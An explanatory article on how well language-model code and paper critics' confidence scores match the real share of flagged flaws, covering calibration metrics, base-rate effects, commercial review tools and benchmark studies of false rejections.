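# Calibration of language model critics' confidence that a flagged flaw is real

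## What a critic's confidence score claims and how it is checked

Language models now review computer code, mathematical proofs, scientific papers and the answers of other models. A critic is a language model asked to find and describe flaws in a piece of work, and a flag is a critic's specific claim that a flaw exists at a given place. Many critics attach a confidence score to each flag. For example, a code review tool might write "92% confident this line dereferences a null pointer", meaning that the program may try to read memory through an address that points nowhere, which usually crashes it. A programmer can use the score to decide whether to check the line, and an automated pipeline can use it to decide whether to show the flag.

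A programmer can check a critic's 92% confidence score only across many flags, because any single line either has the bug or does not. If the programmer checks every flag scored at 92%, about 92 in 100 should turn out to be real. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines calibration more generally: when a calibrated predictor attaches confidence p to a set of predictions, the share that prove correct is also p. With 50 flags, chance alone can move the observed share by about seven and a half points either way, so 50 are too few to distinguish a true rate of 92% from one of 86%. With a thousand flags, the margin falls below two points.

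Developers rarely publish such a check, even for ordinary question answering. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They found results on dozens of capability and safety tests but no calibration figures. They offer this as an illustration rather than a full survey.

### Some flaw, this flaw, a flaw that matters

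A reader could take the 92% as the chance that the file has a bug somewhere, the chance that this line has this bug, or a rating of how much the bug matters. These can differ widely. Suppose a critic raises ten flags on a file, each with an independent 30% chance of being real. The chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A tool could correctly report 97% for the file even though, on average, seven in ten of its flags would be false. Many verifiers, models that score whether a piece of work is correct, produce only a figure for the whole file or proof.

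A calibration check on flags tests only whether a flaw is real, not whether it matters. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that looked for mistakes in published AI papers. Researchers reviewed all 316 of its flags on 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. They judged 86 of the confirmed mistakes to be substantive, so only 27% of the flags were both real and substantive. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists rated a criticism's significance only if they had first decided that the issue existed in the paper and the criticism stated it clearly. Conventional code scanners also separate the two judgments. GitHub's *Metadata for CodeQL queries* has one field for precision, the percentage of a query's results that are true positives,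 and another for severity.

### Only the flags that the critic raised

The check also leaves out everything the critic passed over. In symbols, a critic is calibrated when

$$P(\text{flaw is real} \mid \text{critic flagged it, score} = s) = s.$$

A critic can be perfectly calibrated even if it flags only one glaring typo per document, at 99% confidence, and misses every other flaw. The checker in *To Err Is Human* found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted. The confidence scores on its flags could not have revealed the other 40%.

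A critic's confidence score has to be calibrated over the items the critic flags. Critics that write prose usually decide what to mention as they write and add the score afterwards, so whatever leads them to mention something also affects which flags the score must be calibrated over. By contrast, if a model scored every line of a file, those scores were calibrated over all lines, and the tool showed every line above a cutoff, the flags shown would also be calibrated.

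A new prompt can change the set of flags a critic raises, even if the model stays the same. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compares AI reviewers on real papers, with a panel judging which flags on clean copies are clearly false. On machine-learning papers, a more structured prompt cut GPT-5.5's flags from 131 to 69 and its clearly false ones from 12 to 9. But the share of clearly false flags rose from 9% to 13%, because the prompt roughly halved the number of general comments, which are rarely wrong. A confidence level that suited the first set of flags would be too high for the second.

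### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a model's **stated confidence** is to ask for it. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model sees a question and its own full response, then rates its confidence that the answer is correct from 0 to 100, and the researchers divide the number by 100. A critic would instead rate its confidence that the flaw it flagged is real. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) includes a variant in which the model reasons step by step before giving the number.

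Stated confidence works with any model that returns text, and it is the only kind most users see. But it depends on how the prompt presents the claim. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite earlier work in which models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. A critic may therefore be overconfident when it scores its own flags. Scoring someone else's claim can also be unreliable. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five open models answers and asked only for the probability that each was correct. The stated probabilities barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

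**Token-probability confidence** is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer, rather than a number it writes out. Before producing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses these probabilities to get a quantity it calls P(True). The prompt gives a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False, and ends with "The proposed answer is:". P(True) is the probability the model then assigns to (A). With the null-pointer flag, the proposed answer would be the claim that this line dereferences a null pointer.

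Small differences in how confidence is computed from token probabilities change the score. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* uses the raw probability of the "True" token, whereas *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), a study of models that read images, rescales the probabilities of "True" and "False" to sum to one. If a model assigns 0.6 to "True", 0.2 to "False" and 0.2 to other tokens, the raw confidence is 0.6 and the rescaled confidence is 0.75.

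Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples, with scores typically close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration, and on short-answer tasks models were better at judging an answer when they could also see several of their other attempts at the question. The models had up to 52 billion parameters, and most had no later training on human preferences. The few with such training looked badly miscalibrated until the researchers flattened their probabilities with a single adjustment.

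How well token probability ranks answers also depends on the text before the tokens. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed, changed only the prompt before it, and measured the probability of the answer's own words rather than P(True). The chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one rose from 0.57 to 0.76 on average. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change reversed whether token probability or stated confidence ranked the answers better. Anyone who reports that one beats the other therefore has to say which prompt came before the tokens.

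A hybrid exists. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a confidence is a single digit standing for a tenth of the scale, and the researchers average over the probabilities of all ten digits:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right).$$

A model with equal weight on 6 and 9 then gets 0.80, whichever of the two it would have written.

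**Agreement between runs** needs no access to probabilities, just repeated calls. The tool runs the critic several times on the same work and counts. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* defines the confidence in an answer a as the share of m samples that match it, with 20 samples as an example:

$$c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[a^{(j)} = a].$$

If 17 of 20 runs flag the null pointer, the confidence is 0.85. Flags are harder to match than short answers because two runs may point to the same line for different reasons, or to different lines for the same reason, and somebody has to decide whether those count as one flag. Agreement also measures repeatability rather than correctness. If the model overlooks a safeguard in the code every time, all 20 runs can report the same false bug, and the confidence will be 1.0.

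A **probe** estimates confidence from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. To build one for a critic, researchers would collect flags that people have labelled real or false, record the activations at the end of each flag, and train a small classifier to predict the label from them. The classifier's output on a new flag is the confidence score. *Grounded or Guessing?* lists two such methods. Both need training and access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an interface rarely give.

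Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output on a model to predict whether it would answer a given question correctly. They sampled 30 answers per question and used the mix of right and wrong answers as the label. They retrained the whole model along with the new output, whereas a probe normally leaves the model unchanged. After training on trivia alone, the output scored a question the model could answer above one it could not 86% of the time on new trivia, and 61% of the time on a story-completion task. Adding three other tasks to the training, including story completion, raised the 61% to 85%. A probe trained on one kind of flag may likewise do worse on another.

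### Measuring the match

Every measure of confidence needs, for each flag, the score c and a label y that is 1 if the flaw is real and 0 if not. The labels must be accurate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compared results on a customer-service benchmark with and without 24 tasks that earlier work had found to contain errors. The measured calibration of AI agents improved without those tasks, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. A critic likewise looks overconfident when it confidently flags a real bug that its human checkers fail to recognise.

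A hypothetical critic flags 100 possible flaws. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 39 of those are real. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 18 of those are real. In total, 57 of the 100 flagged flaws are real.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts flags into B bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and observed frequency, weighting each bin by its size:

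$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\right|.$$

In the 0.9 group, 65% of flags are real, a gap of 0.25. In the 0.6 group, 45% are real, a gap of 0.15. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the flags gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.21. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench* that the choice of bins can change the ECE. If a critic scored half its flags 0.9 and half 0.7, and 80% were real in each half, separate bins would give an ECE of 0.1. One wide bin would give zero, because the overconfidence in the first half would cancel the underconfidence in the second.

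The Brier score uses no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and label:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Here the Brier score is (39 × 0.1² + 21 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.4² + 22 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.282, and lower is better. The 21 false flags at 0.9 contribute 0.17 of it. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability, which also makes the score useful as a training reward. If 65% of a group of flags are real, reporting a confidence of 0.65 for each gives an average score of 0.2275, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.29.

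Whether 0.282 is good depends on how hard the flags were to call. The Brier skill score compares it with the score from giving every flag the base rate π, the share of flags that are real:

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

With a base rate of π = 0.57, the reference Brier score is 0.245 and the skill is about −0.15. A programmer who knew the base rate would do better to ignore the critic's numbers and treat each flag as 57% likely to be real. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found similarly poor results when they asked 15 models for their stated confidence on 200 four-option questions. Five had worse Brier scores than random guessing with 25% confidence each time.

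AUROC ignores the size of the numbers and looks at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real flag has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{real}} > c_{\text{false}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{real}} = c_{\text{false}}).$$

The example has 57 × 43 = 2,451 pairs of a real and a false flag. The real flag scores higher in 858 of them and ties in 1,215. With each tie counted as half, AUROC is 1,465.5 / 2,451, or about 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. Rabanser and colleagues print the formula with a strict inequality, which, read literally, gives no credit for ties. This critic would then get 0.35, worse than guessing, even though flags with its higher score are more likely to be real. The treatment of ties matters because critics that write only a few round numbers produce many of them.

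Recalibration fits a mapping from scores to observed frequencies on labelled examples. In this case, it would replace the two groups' scores with their observed frequencies, 0.65 and 0.45. The last row of the table gives all 100 flags the same score.

| Scores on the same 100 flags | ECE | Brier | Skill | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as the critic wrote them | 0.21 | 0.282 | −0.15 | 0.60 |
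| 0.65 and 0.45, relabelled | 0 | 0.236 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| 0.57 for every flag | 0 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.50 |

Relabelling removes all of the calibration error but leaves a critic barely more useful than the base rate. The flags stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change, and the two groups are still not very different, with 65% of flags real in one and 45% in the other. No relabelling of the two groups can separate real flaws from false ones any better. The last row also has an ECE of zero, but its scores give no information about which flags to check first.

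In practice, too, calibration can improve without ranking improving. Rabanser and colleagues had agents built on 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, rate their confidence after finishing each task. The recent models were noticeably better calibrated. But on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, their scores didn't separate successes from failures any better, and some of the newest models' scores did so less well. On customer-service tasks, this separation generally improved.

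### Why precision moves with the base rate

Calibration also depends on how common flaws are in the work under review. Suppose a checker catches 80% of flawed items and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Given 1,000 items of which 5% are flawed, it flags 40 of the 50 flawed items and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are real, is 40 / 135, or 30%. If only 1% are flawed, it flags 8 flawed items and 99 sound ones, and precision drops to 7.5%. On a test set that is half flawed and half sound, the same checker would have a precision of 89%. In general, with π now the share of items that are flawed,

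$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{hit rate}}{\pi \cdot \text{hit rate} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{false-positive rate}}.$$

When flaws are rare, catching more of them barely raises precision. At a 1% base rate, raising the hit rate from 80% to 100% moves precision only from 7.5% to 9%. To reach 90% precision with an 80% hit rate, the checker could wrongly flag no more than about one sound item in 1,100. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about systems that detect computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is their limiting factor. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches the same result for language models that label rule-breaking posts. When violations are rare, the false-positive rate accounts for most of the error in the measured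 total.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how prevalence affects the precision of a detector that is not a language model. It scans share-index futures prices for the jumps that follow economic announcements, and official calendars show which detections are real. They ran it on three sets of dates. Real announcements fell on 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the dates, and precision was 100%, 91% and 18% respectively. Averaging the first two precisions would have predicted about 95% for the last set. The formula gave 17.7%, but it used the hit rate measured on that same set.

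A confidence score that is accurate at one rate of flaws can be far too high at a lower rate, even if the critic is just as good at telling flawed items from sound ones. Suppose a critic's score of 0.9 is exactly right on a test set in which half the items are flawed. Because the set has equal numbers of flawed and sound items, the score must be nine times as common on flawed items as on sound ones. If that ratio holds when only 5% of items are flawed, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 32% chance of a real flaw. When 1% are flawed, it corresponds to 8%.

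Reliability can differ just as much between kinds of flag on the same papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the panel judged 3% of the frontier systems' combined flags about general issues clearly false, compared with 30% of their flags about mathematics on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers. A single confidence level for all these flags would be too low for the general ones and too high for the mathematical ones.

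### A low calibration error on rare successes

A low base rate can also make good calibration look more useful than it is. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to prove 398 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. Each model stated its confidence while writing the proof. Three runs of GPT-5.5 then judged each proof, which counted as accepted if at least two runs passed it. The models were rating their own proofs rather than flaws they had flagged in someone else's work, but the same arithmetic applies. The paper measures calibration error with a variant of ECE that squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares, and takes the square root.

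| Model and effort setting | RMS calibration error (%) | Proofs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, xhigh | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 4.3 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 10.8 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 11.7 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 17.3 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 19.1 | 10.8 |

Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort had the lowest calibration error but also the fewest accepted proofs, about 8 out of 398. With all the proofs in one bin, a model that gave each proof 0% confidence would have an error of 2.0%, and one that gave each proof 2% would have an error of almost zero. In both cases, the scores would be the same for accepted and rejected proofs, so they couldn't be used to identify the eight that were accepted. Yang and colleagues also conclude that the low errors are consistent with a model that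 puts its confidence near a low acceptance rate, and do not show that it can identify its rare successes.

The researchers call for Brier scores, diagrams of confidence against frequency, and expert labels before anyone draws further conclusions from the figures. A raw Brier score, where lower is better, would also need careful interpretation here. Assigning 2% to all 398 proofs gives a score of about 0.02, far better than the 0.282 of the critic with 100 flags, but its skill score is zero.

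## Code review tools that score each finding and apply a cutoff

OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early code critic, attached no probability to its flags. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it from a GPT-4-family model to review ChatGPT's code. Paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each bug, and then rated several critiques of the edited code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict those ratings, and trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors took a median of about fifty minutes per review.

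CriticGPT also invented more bugs than the contractors. Among the critics tested, those that invented bugs more often were also more likely to catch real ones. Longer critiques were more likely to contain invented bugs and nitpicks. In another part of the study, contractors started from CriticGPT's draft and could delete, edit or add comments. These teams produced fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than the model alone, but more than contractors without help.

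A search procedure let the researchers choose between catching more bugs and making fewer false claims. It forced the critic to keep quoting pieces of code and commenting on them, generated 28 critiques of each answer, and picked the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward-model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted pieces}.$$

A larger λ favours longer critiques. At the four settings the researchers tried, critiques averaged two to five quoted pieces, and the longer ones were more complete but contained more spurious claims. The reward-model score covers a whole critique and predicts how contractors would rank it, so it doesn't give the chance that any one comment is true. The score was still somewhat informative. McAleese and colleagues looked for mistakes in ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, and they found more problems and fewer invented ones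 when they started with the answers whose critiques scored highest.

OpenAI later described CriticGPT as unsuitable for deployment. The company's Codex reviewer, which replaced that design in practice, can search the whole repository and run code. Developers still face the same trade-off, but they adjust it through written instructions, where they can tell the model to report only the most serious and certain problems or everything it finds.

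### The scores in current tools

Code review tools usually work on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Anthropic's *Code Review*, a plugin for the company's programming assistant, has 438,525 installs. It scores each finding from 0 to 100 and by default posts only those at 80 or above. OpenSkillIndex's *Awesome-omni-skill code-review* reproduces the plugin's instructions. Five agents examine the change from different angles, such as obvious bugs, the history of the files, and the project's written guidelines. For each issue they raise, a separate agent running Anthropic's smaller Haiku model assigns the score, based on the pull request and the first agent's description of the issue.

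The scorer gets a written scale with five levels. Its wording covers both whether the issue is real and whether it matters:

| Score | Label | Is it real? | Does it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not confident at all | A false positive that fails "light scrutiny" | Or "a pre-existing issue" |
| 25 | Somewhat confident | "might be a real issue, but may also be a false positive" | If stylistic, the guidelines don't mention it |
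| 50 | Moderately confident | The agent could "verify this is a real issue" | "might be a nitpick", or rare in practice |
| 75 | Highly confident | "very likely it is a real issue" | "very important", or named in the guidelines |
| 100 | Absolutely certain | "definitely a real issue" | "will happen frequently in practice" |

A score of 50 is a stronger claim that the issue exists than a score of 75, because the agent has verified the issue at 50 but finds it only "very likely" at 75. Cherny's *Code Review Plugin*, the plugin's README, shortens the description of the 50 level to "real but minor". A real bug that was already in the code before the change scores 0. If the scorer followed the scale perfectly, nearly all the issues scored 50 would be real, and so would some of those scored 0.

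The cutoff of 80 falls between two of the five levels. The scorer may give scores between levels, but if it uses only the five, the plugin posts only issues scored 100. The plugin would then drop issues that it had rated very likely real and very important. It would also drop a verified bug that corrupts data once a year, because the scale gives rare issues lower scores.

OpenAI publishes a review prompt and an output format for teams that run Codex on their own servers. Under the prompt, the model should list its findings, then judge whether the "patch is correct" or the "patch is incorrect" and give "a confidence score between 0 and 1" for that verdict. The output format also requires a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each finding, which the prompt doesn't mention.

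OpenAI's sample scripts for GitHub and GitLab apply no cutoff and post every finding with its confidence score underneath. Neither the prompt nor the output format defines this score, but the obvious reading is the chance that the issue is real. In the GitHub version, each finding also has a priority from 0 to 3, so the model can rate importance separately. The GitLab version has no priority field. The overall score can also be misread, because a 0.9 beside "patch is correct" means the model is confident there is no serious flaw.

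Anthropic also sells a managed service called Code Review, which shows no confidence scores. Anthropic says that several agents look for different kinds of problem, and then a verification step checks the candidates "against actual code behavior" to remove false positives. The service posts the remaining findings and tags each as important, a nit or pre-existing, so old bugs get a label rather than a score of zero. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. A team can also require evidence for a class of finding, such as a reference to the source line that supports a claim about behaviour.

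### What a cutoff of 80 guarantees

If a tool's scores referred only to whether an issue is real, and were calibrated, at least 80% of the findings it posted would be real over many reviews. The cutoff would also have a clear meaning as a decision. If posting a real finding is worth b and posting a false one costs c, then posting a finding with probability p of being real pays off when pb > (1 − p)c, or

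$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

A cutoff of 0.8 suits a team for which a false comment does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. Even with calibrated scores, the cutoff does not limit how many real bugs the tool drops or never finds.

A cutoff can still help if scores rank findings well but are not calibrated. Suppose a tool produces 200 candidate findings, of which 80 are real. Half of the candidates score 80 or above, and 60 of those are real. Posting only that half raises the share of real findings from 40% to 60% but loses 20 real bugs. Anyone who reads the cutoff as "at least 80% real" is wrong by 20 points. If the tool halved all its scores, the ranking would stay the same, but no finding would reach the cutoff. A team can choose a sensible cutoff by checking a sample of its own findings at each score. It would have to check again after changing the model or prompt, or on a codebase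 where bugs are rarer.

Even that check is awkward with Anthropic's scale, because the team must first decide what counts as a success. It could count every real finding, or only findings that are real, new in this change and important, which is roughly what the plugin is meant to post. The scale gives a verified nitpick 50, but such a finding is almost certainly real and almost certainly unimportant, so its score should be close to 100 under the first definition and close to 0 under the second.

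### What developers' marks can show

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that its own engineers mark less than 1% of the managed service's findings as incorrect. This is encouraging, but checking every finding would be a stronger measurement. Anthropic doesn't say how engineers marked findings or how many they left unmarked. If 100 of 1,000 findings were false and engineers marked only nine of them, the figure would be 0.9%. An engineer in a hurry may also accept a convincing report of a bug that doesn't exist, especially if the suggested change looks harmless.

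Developers can also mark down true findings. In the managed service, they click thumbs-down when a finding is "wrong or noisy", so a true but trivial comment can get the same mark as an invented bug. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports over 80% positive reactions from developers at OpenAI, where a Codex model reviews all internal pull requests. That figure measures whether developers liked the comments. To measure whether the flaws were real, somebody would have to take a random sample of findings and try to reproduce each failure, for instance by writing a test that the code should pass but doesn't.

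Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives calibration data in its documentation or announcements for these tools. The plugin's README states that issues scored 80 or above "are usually correct", but doesn't report how many were. Even if every mark were right, the 1% figure couldn't show whether the scores are calibrated, because it comes from the service that shows no scores.

### How often reviewers reject correct code

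Controlled tests give better evidence about false flags, because researchers start with code they believe is correct. In most of these tests, the reviewer gives a verdict on the whole program rather than a score for each flag. But if the program really has no flaws, any flaw the reviewer cites in rejecting it is false.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short Python programs, each in a correct and a buggy version, along with a written requirement. They asked whether each program met the requirement, using one prompt for a verdict alone, another for a verdict and an explanation, and a third for a verdict followed, if it was no, by an explanation and a corrected program. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26% of correct programs when asked for a verdict alone, 59% when asked to explain, and 73% when asked to explain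 and fix. The share of buggy programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero. Mistral's model, however, rejected slightly fewer correct HumanEval programs when asked to explain.

Jin and Chen suggest that asking for a repair biases models towards finding fault. The request can affect the verdict even though the verdict comes first in the answer, because the model reads the whole prompt before answering. They also sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting supposedly correct code. Almost half claimed a logic error, often without an example demonstrating it, and another 14% cited requirements nobody had stated.

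Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* and audited the labels that marked programs as correct or defective. The original code for verifying one benchmark defined its tests but never ran them. Farrag ran stronger tests, removed programs whose labels failed the audit, and added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks. Further checks found 79 defective programs among those the audit had passed as correct. The table shows how often models rejected programs labelled correct. Farrag calculated the averages in the top row from Jin and Chen's results.

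| Study and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 18.8 |
| Farrag, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 5.4 |
| Farrag, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% | 5.4 |
| Farrag, labels after further checks | 3.7% | 5.9% | 2.2 |

In both studies, asking for explanations and fixes produced more false rejections, but the number differed. Labels can't explain the whole difference, because the newer models rejected about a third as many programs even under the original scoring. Models, settings and access routes all changed between the studies, and Farrag doesn't separate their effects. The relative increases were similar, with the fuller prompt multiplying rejections by 1.45 in the original study and by 1.37 to 1.51 in the replication's main comparisons.

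Incorrect labels also mislead readers about why models reject code. In one round of checks, Farrag confirmed 39 more defective programs among those that reviewers had rejected, and in 29 cases a reviewer had named the actual defect. Some explanations that Jin and Chen classed as mistaken may also have been right.

Explanations have benefits as well as extra false alarms. When the newer models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93% of their fixes passed the task's tests, and model judges found that 99.5% of their explanations identified the planted bug. Jin and Chen reported much lower agreement, 38% to 75%, but they scored whether an explanation matched a category of bug rather than whether it pointed to the faulty code.

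How far a developer should trust a rejection still depends on how common bugs are. If 10 of every 100 programs are buggy, Farrag's lowest error rates imply that the fuller prompt would reject 9.9 buggy programs and 5.3 correct ones, so 65% of rejections would be right. If 30 are buggy, 88% of rejections would be right.

Letting a reviewer run code doesn't automatically remove false flags. Farrag also tested OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, on the audited HumanEval programs, and it rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct. The agent used commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. Running only the fix can show it works, but not that the original was broken. A verification step like the one in Anthropic's managed service needs to run the code under review and show it failing.

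### Stated confidence on hardware code

Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, asked twelve models for both a verdict and a confidence on one module at a time. The test has 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, and simulations confirmed the labels. The models rejected 2% to 59% of the correct modules, and all but one model missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

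The table shows five of the models. The confidence gap is mean stated confidence minus the share of verdicts that were right, so a positive gap means overconfidence. The last two columns give the share of "buggy" verdicts that are right, calculated from Mahmud's counts, for the test set and for code where one module in ten is buggy.

| Model | Correct modules rejected | Confidence gap (points) | "Buggy" verdicts right, half buggy | "Buggy" verdicts right, 10% buggy |
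|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | −7.2 | 98% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | +3.0 | 95% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | +14.5 | 77% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | +20.8 | 71% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | +25.5 | 63% | 16% |

The gap covers all verdicts, which hides where the errors are. GPT-4.1's mean confidence was about 95%. That was about right for the modules it called correct, where it was right 47 times out of 49, but too high for the modules it called buggy, where it was right only 112 times out of 179. A review tool posts only the buggy verdicts, so the overall gap probably understates the overconfidence its users would see. Gemma's scores could hardly have supported a cutoff, since it reported full confidence on 224 of the 228 modules.

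A model can also be right that a module is buggy but point to a flaw that isn't real. Two model judges and a tie-breaker compared the explanations with the real bugs, and a person checked every explanation labelled false. Across all models, 94% of correct detections identified the real bug. Llama 3.3 70B, however, flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41% of them.

Asking for reasons reduced false rejections in this test, provided the reasons came before the verdict. When Mahmud moved the explanation ahead of the verdict and told GPT-4.1 to trace the circuit step by step, it rejected 19% of correct modules instead of 59%, and its Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.13. However, it also missed 9% of buggy modules instead of 2%. With the same tracing instruction but the verdict still first, it rejected 61% of correct modules. Jin and Chen's prompts also put the verdict first,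 so their results don't show that reasoning makes reviewers worse.

Agreement between runs was a poor indicator of the remaining errors. Mahmud ran GPT-5.4 five times on each module, with some randomness in its answers. All five verdicts agreed on 212 modules, which would give a confidence of 1.0, but they were wrong on 28 of them. Claude Haiku 5.5's unanimous verdicts were wrong on 2 of 215 modules.

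## Audits of whole repositories and whole papers

In the controlled tests of code reviewers, researchers could count false flags because they knew beforehand which programs were correct. Nobody has that information for a real code repository or a published paper, so auditors have to choose a proxy for whether a flag is real. Depending on the proxy, under 10% or over 90% of an agent's flags can count as real.

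Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, used bugs that project maintainers later fixed. They took snapshots of 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories from 1 January 2025 and went through the 13,254 changes made over the next 18 months. Language models picked out the changes that fixed bugs, split them into separate bugs and dropped any that weren't already in the snapshots, leaving 2,457 bugs. Some of these labels are wrong. A GPT-5.6 agent reviewed the bugs and rejected 8.5% of them, and a person rejected 12 in a sample of 100. The agent had rejected only 6 of those 12, so the researchers kept the whole set.

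AI agents (language models that can open files and run commands) then searched the frozen code. With one session per repository, they reported fewer than 100 findings across all 20 repositories. The researchers therefore divided the files into 740 batches and ran a separate session on each, which raised the total to between 2,027 and 8,372 findings, depending on the model and its effort setting. A Gemini model compared the findings with the maintainers' fixes and counted a match if fixing one bug would also fix the other. When tested on 67 matches confirmed by experts, it found 65 or 66 each time and added at most one false match.

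Nine of the ten models audited every repository. The tenth, Claude Opus 5, audited only five, where it did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort. The best run, by GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, found 20.8% of the maintainers' bugs. No run had a precision above 8.1%. Extra effort mostly produced more findings of the same quality. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, reported more than three times as many findings at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, and its precision rose from 6.5% to 7.1%.

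### Findings that nobody fixed

A finding that matches no fix may still be a real bug, because maintainers keep fixing old bugs after 18 months. Paina and colleagues estimate that even a tool that reported exactly the bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years would have scored only 26% to 47%.

A panel of models therefore judged 100 findings from each of nine models. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged every finding. If they disagreed, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra judged it too, and if those two also disagreed, the result was inconclusive. Judges were told to write a short program that triggers the bug through the software's public interface, and to reject a finding if no realistic user or caller would trigger the behaviour or if the project intended it.

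| Model | Findings that match a maintainer's fix | Findings the panel confirmed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6.9% | 95% | 89–98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.7% | 95% | 88–98% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.1% | 94% | 87–98% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.6% | 93% | 86–97% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.0% | 89% | 81–95% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0% | 89% | 81–95% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.4% | 73% | 63–82% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 4.8% | 71% | 60–80% |
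| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.8% | 64% | 54–73% |

In total, the panel confirmed 731 findings, rejected 130 and left 39 undecided, so it confirmed 85% of those it decided. It confirmed 96% of the findings that matched a fix and 84% of those that didn't.

Judges could confirm a finding by reasoning alone if a demonstration was infeasible, for instance because it needed network access, but they had to mark their confidence as low. The validity results don't separate these confirmations from the demonstrated ones. Some judges also assessed findings from their own model. If GPT-5.6 Luna misreads a function during an audit, it may misread it again as a judge, although having to produce a wrong result by running code makes this less likely. Gemini 3.5 Flash was also a judge, and its own findings did poorly.

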